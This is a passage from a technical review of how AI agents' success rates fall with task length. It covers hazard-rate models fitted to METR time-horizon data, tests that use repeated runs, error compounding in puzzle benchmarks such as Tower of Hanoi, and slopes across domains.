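| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 s | 20% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 3.6 min | 23% |

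The Weibull 99% horizon is about a sixth of the logistic one in this example. Ord reports a 20-fold gap between the curves fitted to METR's data, and concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance.

### How a constant risk can look like a falling one

Ord had already raised another possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Some tasks may be riskier than others per minute of human time, and averaging exponential curves with different rates produces a curve whose hazard rate seems to fall.

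Suppose a system has a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind of task and eight hours on another, and an evaluator tests it on equal numbers of each.

| Task length | Riskier kind | Safer kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 h | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 h | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 h | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 h | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

If the evaluator treated the averages as a single survival curve, they would calculate a hazard rate of 0.63 per hour over the first half-hour and 0.09 per hour between four and eight hours. The risk would appear to fall sevenfold, even though it is constant within every task. This happens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the safer kind of task, so the average rate there mostly reflects that kind.

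Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity affects METR's curves in general. A suitable mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can exactly produce any logistic success curve with a slope of at most 0.69 per doubling of task length. A curve meets this condition if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's original curves generally meet it, since their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

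The same goes for Weibull curves with k below 1. Zhao simulated tasks whose hazard rates were constant within each task but differed between tasks. A Weibull fit to the results gave k = 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical estimate for AI systems. The hazard rate within tasks could even be rising, because in Zhao's statistical model the fitted k is only a lower limit on k within tasks. A fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a value within tasks of 0.6, 1 or 3.

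Other evidence makes a mixture plausible. If every task had a constant hazard rate, each task's own curve would have a slope of 0.96. With Moss's difficulty spread of a factor of 4.7, the averaging formula from the first section would reduce this to about 0.57, almost exactly METR's shared slope. Constant risk within each task and a separately estimated difficulty spread are therefore enough to explain why the average curve falls gradually.

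### What two runs of the same task can show

Repeated runs provide information that the success curve leaves out. Zhao assumes that a system's chance of success on a particular task is

p = exp(−Z × (t / s)^k)

where Z is how risky the task is for its length, and k now describes how risk changes within a task. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times longer also doubles the exponent. Averaging over all the tasks of a given length therefore gives

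P(two runs both succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t)

The curve for succeeding on both of two attempts is the ordinary success curve shifted 1/k doublings towards shorter tasks. If the hazard rate is constant, the shift is exactly one doubling, because attempting a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as attempting a two-hour task once. If the hazard rate rises during a task, attempting the two-hour task once is riskier than attempting the one-hour task twice, and the shift is less than one doubling. If the hazard rate falls, the shift is more than one doubling.

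For example, suppose a system has a slope of 0.6 and averages 50% on one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same one-hour task should both succeed 35% of the time if the hazard rate is constant and 43% of the time if it rises with k = 2. They would both succeed 50% of the time if the system always completed half the tasks and never completed the others. Falling risk would be much harder to detect, because k can't be below about 0.87 in Zhao's model with this slope, so both runs would succeed between 33% and 35% of the time.

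Zhao applied the test to both public versions of METR's data. The table shows estimates of 1/k, with 95% confidence intervals, from pairs of runs that METR started at different times. A dash means there was no such estimate.

| System | Original 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | – |
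| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

On the original tasks, the intervals for all five of the strongest systems were entirely below 1, which suggests a rising risk. In Time Horizon 1.1, this held for three of the five strong systems with enough data. No AI system in either version had an interval entirely above 1 in the main analyses, but this is weak evidence against a falling risk because the test has so little room to detect one.

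Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that uses four runs instead of two. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, it would be four times shorter if the hazard rate were constant.

All of this depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once we account for the task's difficulty. A temporary server fault could make several runs fail together, which would look like a rising risk. Zhao therefore used pairs from different batches, although a fault could still affect several batches. The test also assumes that the average success curve is logistic and that riskiness per task, Z, has the same distribution at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes,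 which casts doubt on the logistic shape.

The newer results also depend on where the human times came from. With all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest systems in Time Horizon 1.1 had intervals for 1/k below 1. None did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, or only tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the typical estimate of 1/k also differed. Across all the systems with enough data, it was 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones. Random errors in human times would normally make 1/k too large, so they could be hiding a rising risk rather than creating the appearance of one.

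Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 wouldn't prove that risk rises during a task. METR records whether a run succeeded, but not when a fatal mistake occurred, and it never tests the same task at two lengths. k measures a change in risk over time only if the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, but longer tasks may contain harder work from the start. A two-hour bug may require a deeper understanding of the software than a one-hour bug, and a system without that understanding would fail regardless of how long it had been working.

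In Zhao's model, the slope of an individual task's curve is 0.96 × k at its 50% point. The previous section's estimates of 1.1 to 1.5 per doubling for individual tasks therefore correspond to k between about 1.1 and 1.6. Those estimates also relied partly on how often repeated runs agree. Both analyses suggest that a task's chance of success falls more steeply with length than it would if the risk of failure were constant, but neither can explain why. Zhao proposes testing shorter and longer versions of the same task, with several runs of each.

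### Making one task longer

A task that repeats the same simple operation is easy to lengthen. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, a model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had all the information it needed and didn't have to plan, so its failures came from carrying out the steps.

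If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake is fatal, the number of steps a system can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the 50% horizon ten times longer, from 69 steps to 693.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But by the fifteenth turn, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just the result of early errors being carried forward.

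To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the record was itself a problem. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record was all correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

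Of these effects, only the longer record raises the hazard rate, meaning the risk at each step of making the first fatal mistake. Any mistake is fatal in this task, so by the time self-conditioning makes further errors more likely, the run has already failed. The longer record raised the risk of a first mistake for small models, but apparently hardly at all for the largest ones over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters more in ordinary work, where a system can often repair an early mistake unless further mistakes follow.

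Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that didn't reason, but asking models to check their work did not reliably solve the problem. Since the strongest current systems generally reason before answering, they may be much less prone to self-conditioning than the models in the main experiment.

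Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a system could perform in a single turn. Even very large models could not manage more than six steps at 80% accuracy without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 with it, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the risk was the same at every step, GPT-5 made a fatal error about once in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about once in 540. Sinha and colleagues argue that the failures of reasoning models on long puzzles may also be errors of execution.

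The risk can also rise in one part of a job while staying fairly stable in others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 short records without reasoning. For each record, the model had to increase a counter, add two numbers and notice whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, totalling 8,000 steps, it never got the counter wrong, and its error rate on the additions stayed fairly stable. But the hazard rate for the repeated-code check rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

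That rise came at least partly from the task getting harder. Codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late, and by then there were more old codes to confuse with new ones. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first. The hazard rate can therefore rise because later steps are harder, even if the system handles steps of a given difficulty equally well throughout.

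Serval also tested whether the model would correct a mistake by changing one of its recorded counter values by 10 after about 100 steps. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong value. When a reminder of the correct value appeared before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

### Mistakes that become fatal later

In realistic tasks, failure can come long after the error that caused it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. A clean run has a 3% chance of contamination at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing.

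The hazard rate rises even though these chances stay constant. A clean run can't fail immediately, so the risk on the first step is zero. If the system never corrects its errors, the risk rises to about 1% per step after ten steps and nearly 3% after a hundred, because more of the surviving runs are contaminated. About 11% of runs survive a hundred steps. If the system instead has a 25% chance of correcting a contaminated run at each step, the risk levels off at about 0.5% per step and around 60% of runs survive a hundred steps. A rising hazard rate may therefore reflect poor recovery, even if the rate of new mistakes stays constant.

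Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several AI agents work together. A language model read the full record of each run and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it.

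The early faults suggest that the risk of a decisive mistake may be highest near the start, when a system interprets the task and chooses a plan. If such faults occurred at a constant rate, a median position 18% of the way through the run would require almost every run to contain one. However, failed runs can continue long after the fault, which makes it seem earlier as a share of the run. In one run from another dataset, an agent asked the wrong colleague for information and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The study also has no successful runs for comparison, so it can't measure a hazard rate.

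Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled it. These estimates are rough because they come from the researchers' reading of notes on what went wrong.

### A test of exponential decline

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks for AI agents, treats the assumption that errors at each step are independent as a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs either going well or going badly wrong.

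Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested two consequences of an exponential law for reasoning models:

accuracy = exp(−λ × complexity)

Complexity here means the smallest number of basic steps needed to solve a question, and λ is how quickly accuracy declines as complexity increases. Calculating this number of steps is usually impossible, so the researchers tested predictions that don't require it.

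One prediction is that accuracy falls as complexity rises. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and coding, each with 30 versions. For example, version 1 of a matrix question required one update and version 30 required 30. Across all the questions, accuracy fell consistently as the number of steps increased for all ten models, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. But any steadily falling curve would pass this test, whether the hazard rate was constant, rising or falling.

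The other prediction is that a model that answers one question correctly 80% of the time and an unrelated question 70% of the time should answer both correctly 56% of the time when they appear together. Zhang and colleagues combined 500 mathematics questions into 250 pairs from different subjects. They added up the absolute differences between the actual and predicted logarithms of accuracy, then divided by the predicted total. A perfect match would score 0, but the models scored between 0.69 and 2.37, and the researchers concluded that the law does not hold for current models.

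That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because they estimated each accuracy from only eight answers. If a model had a true success rate of 90% on every question and the law held exactly, chance alone would still produce a score of roughly 0.9. Four of the ten models scored below that. The real questions vary in difficulty, so 0.9 isn't an exact threshold, but the scores can't distinguish a failure of the law from sampling noise. Ignoring the signs also hides whether pairs were harder or easier than predicted, and therefore whether the risk rises or falls when a model has more to do.

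## Reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size

One-hour software tasks vary widely in difficulty, which flattens the average success curve. Puzzles largely avoid this problem, because every standard seven-disk Tower of Hanoi is the same puzzle. The number of moves in the shortest solution also provides a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on AI results.

The best-known claim that AI performance collapses suddenly comes from puzzles of this kind. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size.

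### The Apple experiment

The researchers used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checkers Jumping:** make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, moving only forwards.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
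- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model based on R1, and o3-mini at two effort settings. For comparison, the researchers also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, which is similar to R1 but doesn't reason first. Each model attempted each puzzle size about 25 times. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

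The table shows roughly where the reasoning models stopped succeeding. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out that River Crossing has no single formula for solution length, because the length also depends on boat size.

| Puzzle | Moves needed for size n | Size at which accuracy nears zero | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
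| Checkers Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers per color | 24 |
| River Crossing | no single formula | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks | at least 30 |

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model failed on the largest ones.

The reasoning models used more tokens for reasoning as the puzzles grew, but they began to use fewer near the size at which accuracy reached zero, despite having plenty left. This drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well such models can use extra reasoning.

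### What compounding errors predict

Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy would fall quickly as disks are added even if the risk of error were the same on every move.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
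| 10 | 1,023 | almost 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

A system that gets 99.9% of moves right usually solves nine disks but almost always fails at twelve. The drop looks sudden on a graph of success against the number of disks because each added disk roughly doubles the solution length. Success falls from 90% to 10% over about four and a half added disks, the same number of doublings as for any task with a constant risk of failure per step. Cutting the error rate to a tenth moves the curve about 3.3 disks to the right without changing its shape.

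This gives a simple test. Under constant risk, each extra disk should roughly square the chance of success. Three kinds of result would show a decline beyond this compounding:

- Success falls from 90% to 10% over far fewer than 4.5 doublings of solution length.
- A system makes more errors in the opening moves of larger puzzles, although smaller puzzles begin with the same moves.
- A system makes more errors in larger puzzles even when it starts every move from a correct position.

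None of these would prove a true threshold, since a risk that rises steadily during a task could also produce the first. If there were a threshold, testing more finely spaced sizes would keep giving steeper slopes. The standard Tower of Hanoi is poorly suited to this test because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

### How the Apple results compare

DeepSeek-R1's reported results fit constant risk fairly well. It solved 18% of attempts with eight disks and none with nine. Under constant risk, it would solve about 3% with nine disks, and 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time. The fall from 18% to zero is therefore not evidence of a threshold.

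Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain this way. With thinking enabled, it was nearly perfect on five disks. Even if its success rate there was only 90%, a constant risk of error per move would predict 42% success on eight disks, but Shojaee and colleagues report almost none.

The positions of Claude's first errors also suggest something more than compounding. The first 31 moves of the eight-disk solution are the same as the solution to a five-disk puzzle, apart from which pegs the disks move between. If Claude had a 10% risk of making an error somewhere in those 31 moves, as assumed above, and the risk per move stayed constant, its failed eight-disk attempts should go wrong after about 110 moves on average. They typically went wrong after only 40 to 50. Its first errors also came earlier with twelve disks than with ten. The risk per move therefore seems to depend on the size of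 the whole puzzle.

The drop in written reasoning could explain this. If a model treats a puzzle as too long to work through and writes out moves with less checking, every move is more likely to be wrong, including the first few. Performance could then fall abruptly because the model changed its approach, even if its ability to carry out each move had no sharp limit.

Compounding also can't explain why models failed River Crossing puzzles that take 11 moves but could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every next move, while other puzzles require a search. Either way, a move can be harder in one puzzle than in another,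 so the sizes at which models fail can't be compared directly across puzzles.

### Objections and reruns

In a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen also argues that the models' failures reflect limits on output rather than on reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the solution for about 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens for the final list of moves. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

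Running out of tokens probably explains some failures, but not illegal moves after 40 or 50 steps. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so the token limit was not the main problem there.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each request continuing from the position the model had reached. In ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The researchers concluded that the difficulty came from the puzzle rather than the length of the answer. However, errors can still compound with this method, because the model has to make 255 correct moves to solve the puzzle with eight disks.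 With a 1% risk of error per move, it would have an 8% chance of success, and ten attempts could easily all fail.

The most serious error in Apple's original study concerned River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers counted attempts at these versions as failures. They have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs and point out that most models already failed with three pairs.

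Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the puzzle and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve it for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four allows a simple routine in which one pair takes each of the others across in turn, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings but almost no planning. Because the success rate doesn't fall steadily as the number of pairs grows, a slope fitted to the number of pairs would be a poor measure of how performance falls with difficulty.

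Lawsen also objected to requiring models to write out every move. Several models did very well when asked instead for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the right method. But the program is a standard textbook exercise and doesn't get longer with more disks, so the test doesn't measure how reliably a model carries out longer procedures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that this was the ability they wanted to measure.

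They ran two more tests, both of which are weaker than they seem. In the first, they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token, to check whether random choices caused the failures. The model then failed completely at eight disks instead of nine. But there is only one standard puzzle of each size, so without random choices every attempt should give nearly the same answer. Accuracy at each size would then be close to either 0% or 100%, and the curve would have to look like a step.

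Second, they gave models an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and one for Checkers Jumping. Accuracy hardly improved, which they interpreted as a failure to follow logical steps. The Tower of Hanoi result is reasonable evidence for this. But the Checkers Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for a solution.

### Later systems and wider sets of puzzles

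In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's, and grouped the puzzle sizes into five or six levels of difficulty. Every model solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding at levels where the other models often failed. GPT-5 Pro also succeeded up to a higher level of Checkers Jumping than any other model, and it passed about 80% of the tests across all puzzles.

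Newer systems can probably solve even larger puzzles. If a Hanoi move were no harder for GPT-5 than an addition in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, GPT-5 would solve the twelve-disk puzzle about two-thirds of the time.

Utsho and colleagues describe an abrupt "reasoning collapse", but they judged it abrupt without fitting a slope. They define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and even a very gradual success curve has such a point. They also did not measure how far apart the difficulty levels are, so a large drop in accuracy between levels three and four may mean only that level four is much harder. They leave statistical estimates of the thresholds to future work.

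They also expected real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. Their own formula for Tower of Hanoi undermines this test because it assumes that errors compound. Under that assumption, a system that follows the right algorithm but makes rare random slips would also appear to collapse as disks are added.

Sometimes a puzzle's difficulty changes abruptly as its size increases. One of the tasks, Boolean satisfiability, asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Random versions with three variables per condition are hardest when there are about 4.26 conditions for each variable. Accuracy could fall sharply as puzzles approach that ratio, even for a system that responds gradually to difficulty.

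*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the problems with Apple's experiment. It generates new problems for 44 tasks, uses solvers to make sure that constraint puzzles have solutions, and keeps problems small enough for a model's output limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Tower of Hanoi stops at eight disks. Limiting the size makes the test fairer, but a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would still solve 77% of the eight-disk puzzles, so the test would miss most of its decline.

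Srivastava and colleagues report that performance across 101 models drops sharply from problems whose difficulty grows polynomially with size to those whose difficulty grows exponentially. This compares different tasks, so it doesn't show how steeply performance falls as any one task gets harder. Comparing curves for individual tasks would also require a common scale of difficulty. The arithmetic lists contain 8 to 64 numbers, so the longest takes about eight times as much work to add up as the shortest. In N-Queens, the solver must place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none can attack another. Going from 4 queens to 12 raises the number of ways to put one queen in each row from 256 to almost nine trillion. Accuracy could therefore decline gradually on arithmetic and abruptly on N-Queens just because one step in size adds much more difficulty in N-Queens.

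Fitting a slope per doubling of solution length would make such comparisons more meaningful and show their uncertainty. With 25 attempts at each of eight Hanoi sizes centered on the 50% point, the standard error would be about 0.12 if the true slope were near 1, as it is under constant risk, and about 0.29 if it were near 2. Apple's 25 attempts per size were therefore enough to distinguish constant risk from a decline twice as steep, provided the sizes covered the whole decline.

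### A fitted curve for Tower of Hanoi

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, did fit a curve. They suggest that small errors in how a language model focuses on earlier text build up until they cause a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which errors can plausibly occur. When q is 2, it simplifies to

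accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then falls faster than under constant risk. At the 50% point, the slope is about 1.9 per doubling, and the fall from 90% to 10% takes 2.2 doublings instead of 4.5. For values of q from 1 to 4, the slope ranges from about 1.2 to 2.9.

Their version of Tower of Hanoi lets the task length vary in much smaller steps. The puzzle always has ten disks, but the model has to write only the first c moves. The prompt gives it a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, and random disk labels prevent it from reproducing a memorized solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all failed on long sequences, and a smooth curve described the decline.

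Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated random errors, not a failure of reasoning, cause the collapse. The fit is good evidence that a steep decline doesn't require a threshold, but weaker evidence for their explanation, because a version of the formula in which errors accumulate differently fitted about equally well. They also found that a constant, independent risk of error for each token didn't fit the data well across their eight tasks.

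Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. They suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one method, the formula fitted again. A change of method could produce a real threshold, which a smooth curve fitted to the results could hide.

### Starting every step from a correct position

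A more direct test gives a system the correct position before each step, so earlier mistakes can't accumulate. *LEAD* (2026) describes such a test for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The model receives only the current position and the solution strategy, then writes one move and the resulting position. Any errors must then come from that step and not from a long history.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) applied a similar idea to a different task and newer systems. A hidden logical formula has many terms. The model receives the correct terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must identify the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

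| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, both systems almost always failed when the list was long, even though every term in it was correct. But errors can still compound within a single step, because the model has to account for all the known terms to find the next one. If each known term added the same risk, 3% success with 127 terms would imply about 65% with 15. Claude's 6 out of 10 fits that prediction, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 10 out of 10 would happen only about 1% of the time, so its decline was probably steeper. Three list lengths are too few to show whether it had a threshold.

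Being able to run code prevented nearly all of the decline. Koplow and colleagues used smaller models to test whether writing a program was enough to explain the benefit. After a model had solved one step with code, they left the working program in its history, disabled code execution and asked for the next term. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing, and allowing up to three revisions did not help.

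## Steepness compared across coding, mathematics, video and office work

Most of the slopes on a human-time scale so far come from METR's software tasks. Their average of about 0.6 per doubling could be typical of AI systems or specific to self-contained software problems that a program can grade. Two projects have fitted the same kind of curve to other work. METR compared nine existing benchmarks, and the research group MIT FutureTech asked workers to rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The resulting slopes range from steep to almost flat, but a flat slope can reflect how the researchers measured difficulty as well as how AI systems fail.

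### METR's nine benchmarks

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the time-horizon method to benchmarks in software, mathematics, science, computer use, video, robotics and driving. Some benchmarks came with human completion times, and Kwa and Cheng estimated the rest.

Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so the fitted curve includes a correction for guessing:

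P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(s(x − x₅₀)))

Here c is the guessing floor from IRT, and the other symbols are as before. On a four-option test c is 25%, so a system at its 50% point scores 62.5%.

Kwa and Cheng also judged a time horizon to be meaningless if the slope is below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At a slope of 0.25, the odds of failure are multiplied by only 1.28 when a task becomes twice as long, and the 80% horizon is 1/47 of the 50% horizon. When the slope is this shallow, small errors in measured success rates cause large errors in horizons. If a few faulty questions lower a system's measured success rate from 50% to 45% at every length, its 50% horizon falls by about a fifth at a slope of 0.6, more than two-fifths at 0.25, and more than four-fifths at 0.08.

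Measuring a slope requires success rates for tasks of different lengths. Some benchmarks had only one overall score for each system, so Kwa and Cheng had to assume a slope for them. The horizons for those benchmarks are therefore not evidence about steepness.

| Benchmark | Content | Slope per doubling of human time |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming problems | steep |
| METR's own suite | software, machine learning, cybersecurity | about 0.6 |
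| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | weakens as systems approach the top score |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | nearly flat |
| Benchmarks with overall scores only | various | assumed, not measured |

LiveCodeBench's curve is probably steep because its problems are alike. Each has a short statement and a set of tests for the program to pass, and a problem that takes people longer usually needs a harder idea. The difficulty spread should therefore be small, so averaging should flatten the curve less than it does for METR's more varied tasks.

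On Video-MME, people spend much of their time watching the video. A question about an hour-long video may depend on a single scene, which makes it slow for a person to answer but not necessarily hard for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR concluded the time horizon was not a sound measure for video understanding.

Faulty questions could explain the weakening slope on GPQA Diamond. Suppose a strong system would correctly answer 97% of short questions and 90% of questions four times as long, a slope of 0.64 per doubling of length. If 8% of the answer keys are wrong at both lengths, its measured scores fall to 89% and 83%, and the slope falls to 0.27. For a weaker system that would score 60% and 30%, the same faults reduce the slope only from 0.63 to 0.59. A benchmark's slope can therefore appear to flatten as systems improve because faulty questions cause a growing share of the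 remaining failures.

Differences in the position of the curve are better established than differences in its slope. In a later note for METR, Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI systems perceive screens poorly. If both slopes were 0.6, the computer-use curve would have the same shape as the software curve but be shifted five to seven doublings in task length towards shorter tasks. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

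Even within software, the curve can be steep on one scale of difficulty and flat on another. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, and OpenAI observed that a job's price did not correlate with AI systems' success. Kwa considers price a reasonable proxy for engineers' hours but can't explain the result. One possibility is that clients also pay for urgency, or for work that is tedious but not difficult.

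### Workers' ratings of AI answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind outside software. Its tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4 picked out the 11,768 tasks, of 18,786, on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. For each of these, GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed to produce an answer.

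Forty-one language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. The researchers used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each participant read one scenario, rated answers from five models and reported how long the task would take a person. A rating of 7 out of 9 meant that a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits, and the researchers counted ratings of 7 or more as successes.

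The first version of the study had about 17,000 ratings. The researchers later discarded and recollected about 43% of the original data because of failed attention checks and other signs of poor quality. The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

In the larger dataset, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, or 0.08 per doubling. Across the middle 80% of reported times, from 30 minutes to 25 hours, the fitted success rate falls from 65% to 54%. With METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, it would fall from 65% to about 6%.

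A slope of 0.08 also implies that success would take 54 doublings to fall from 90% to 10%. If the 90% point were one second, the 10% point would be more than 500 million years. The fitted curve therefore describes how success changes over the observed range, but not where AI systems become reliable or start to fail completely.

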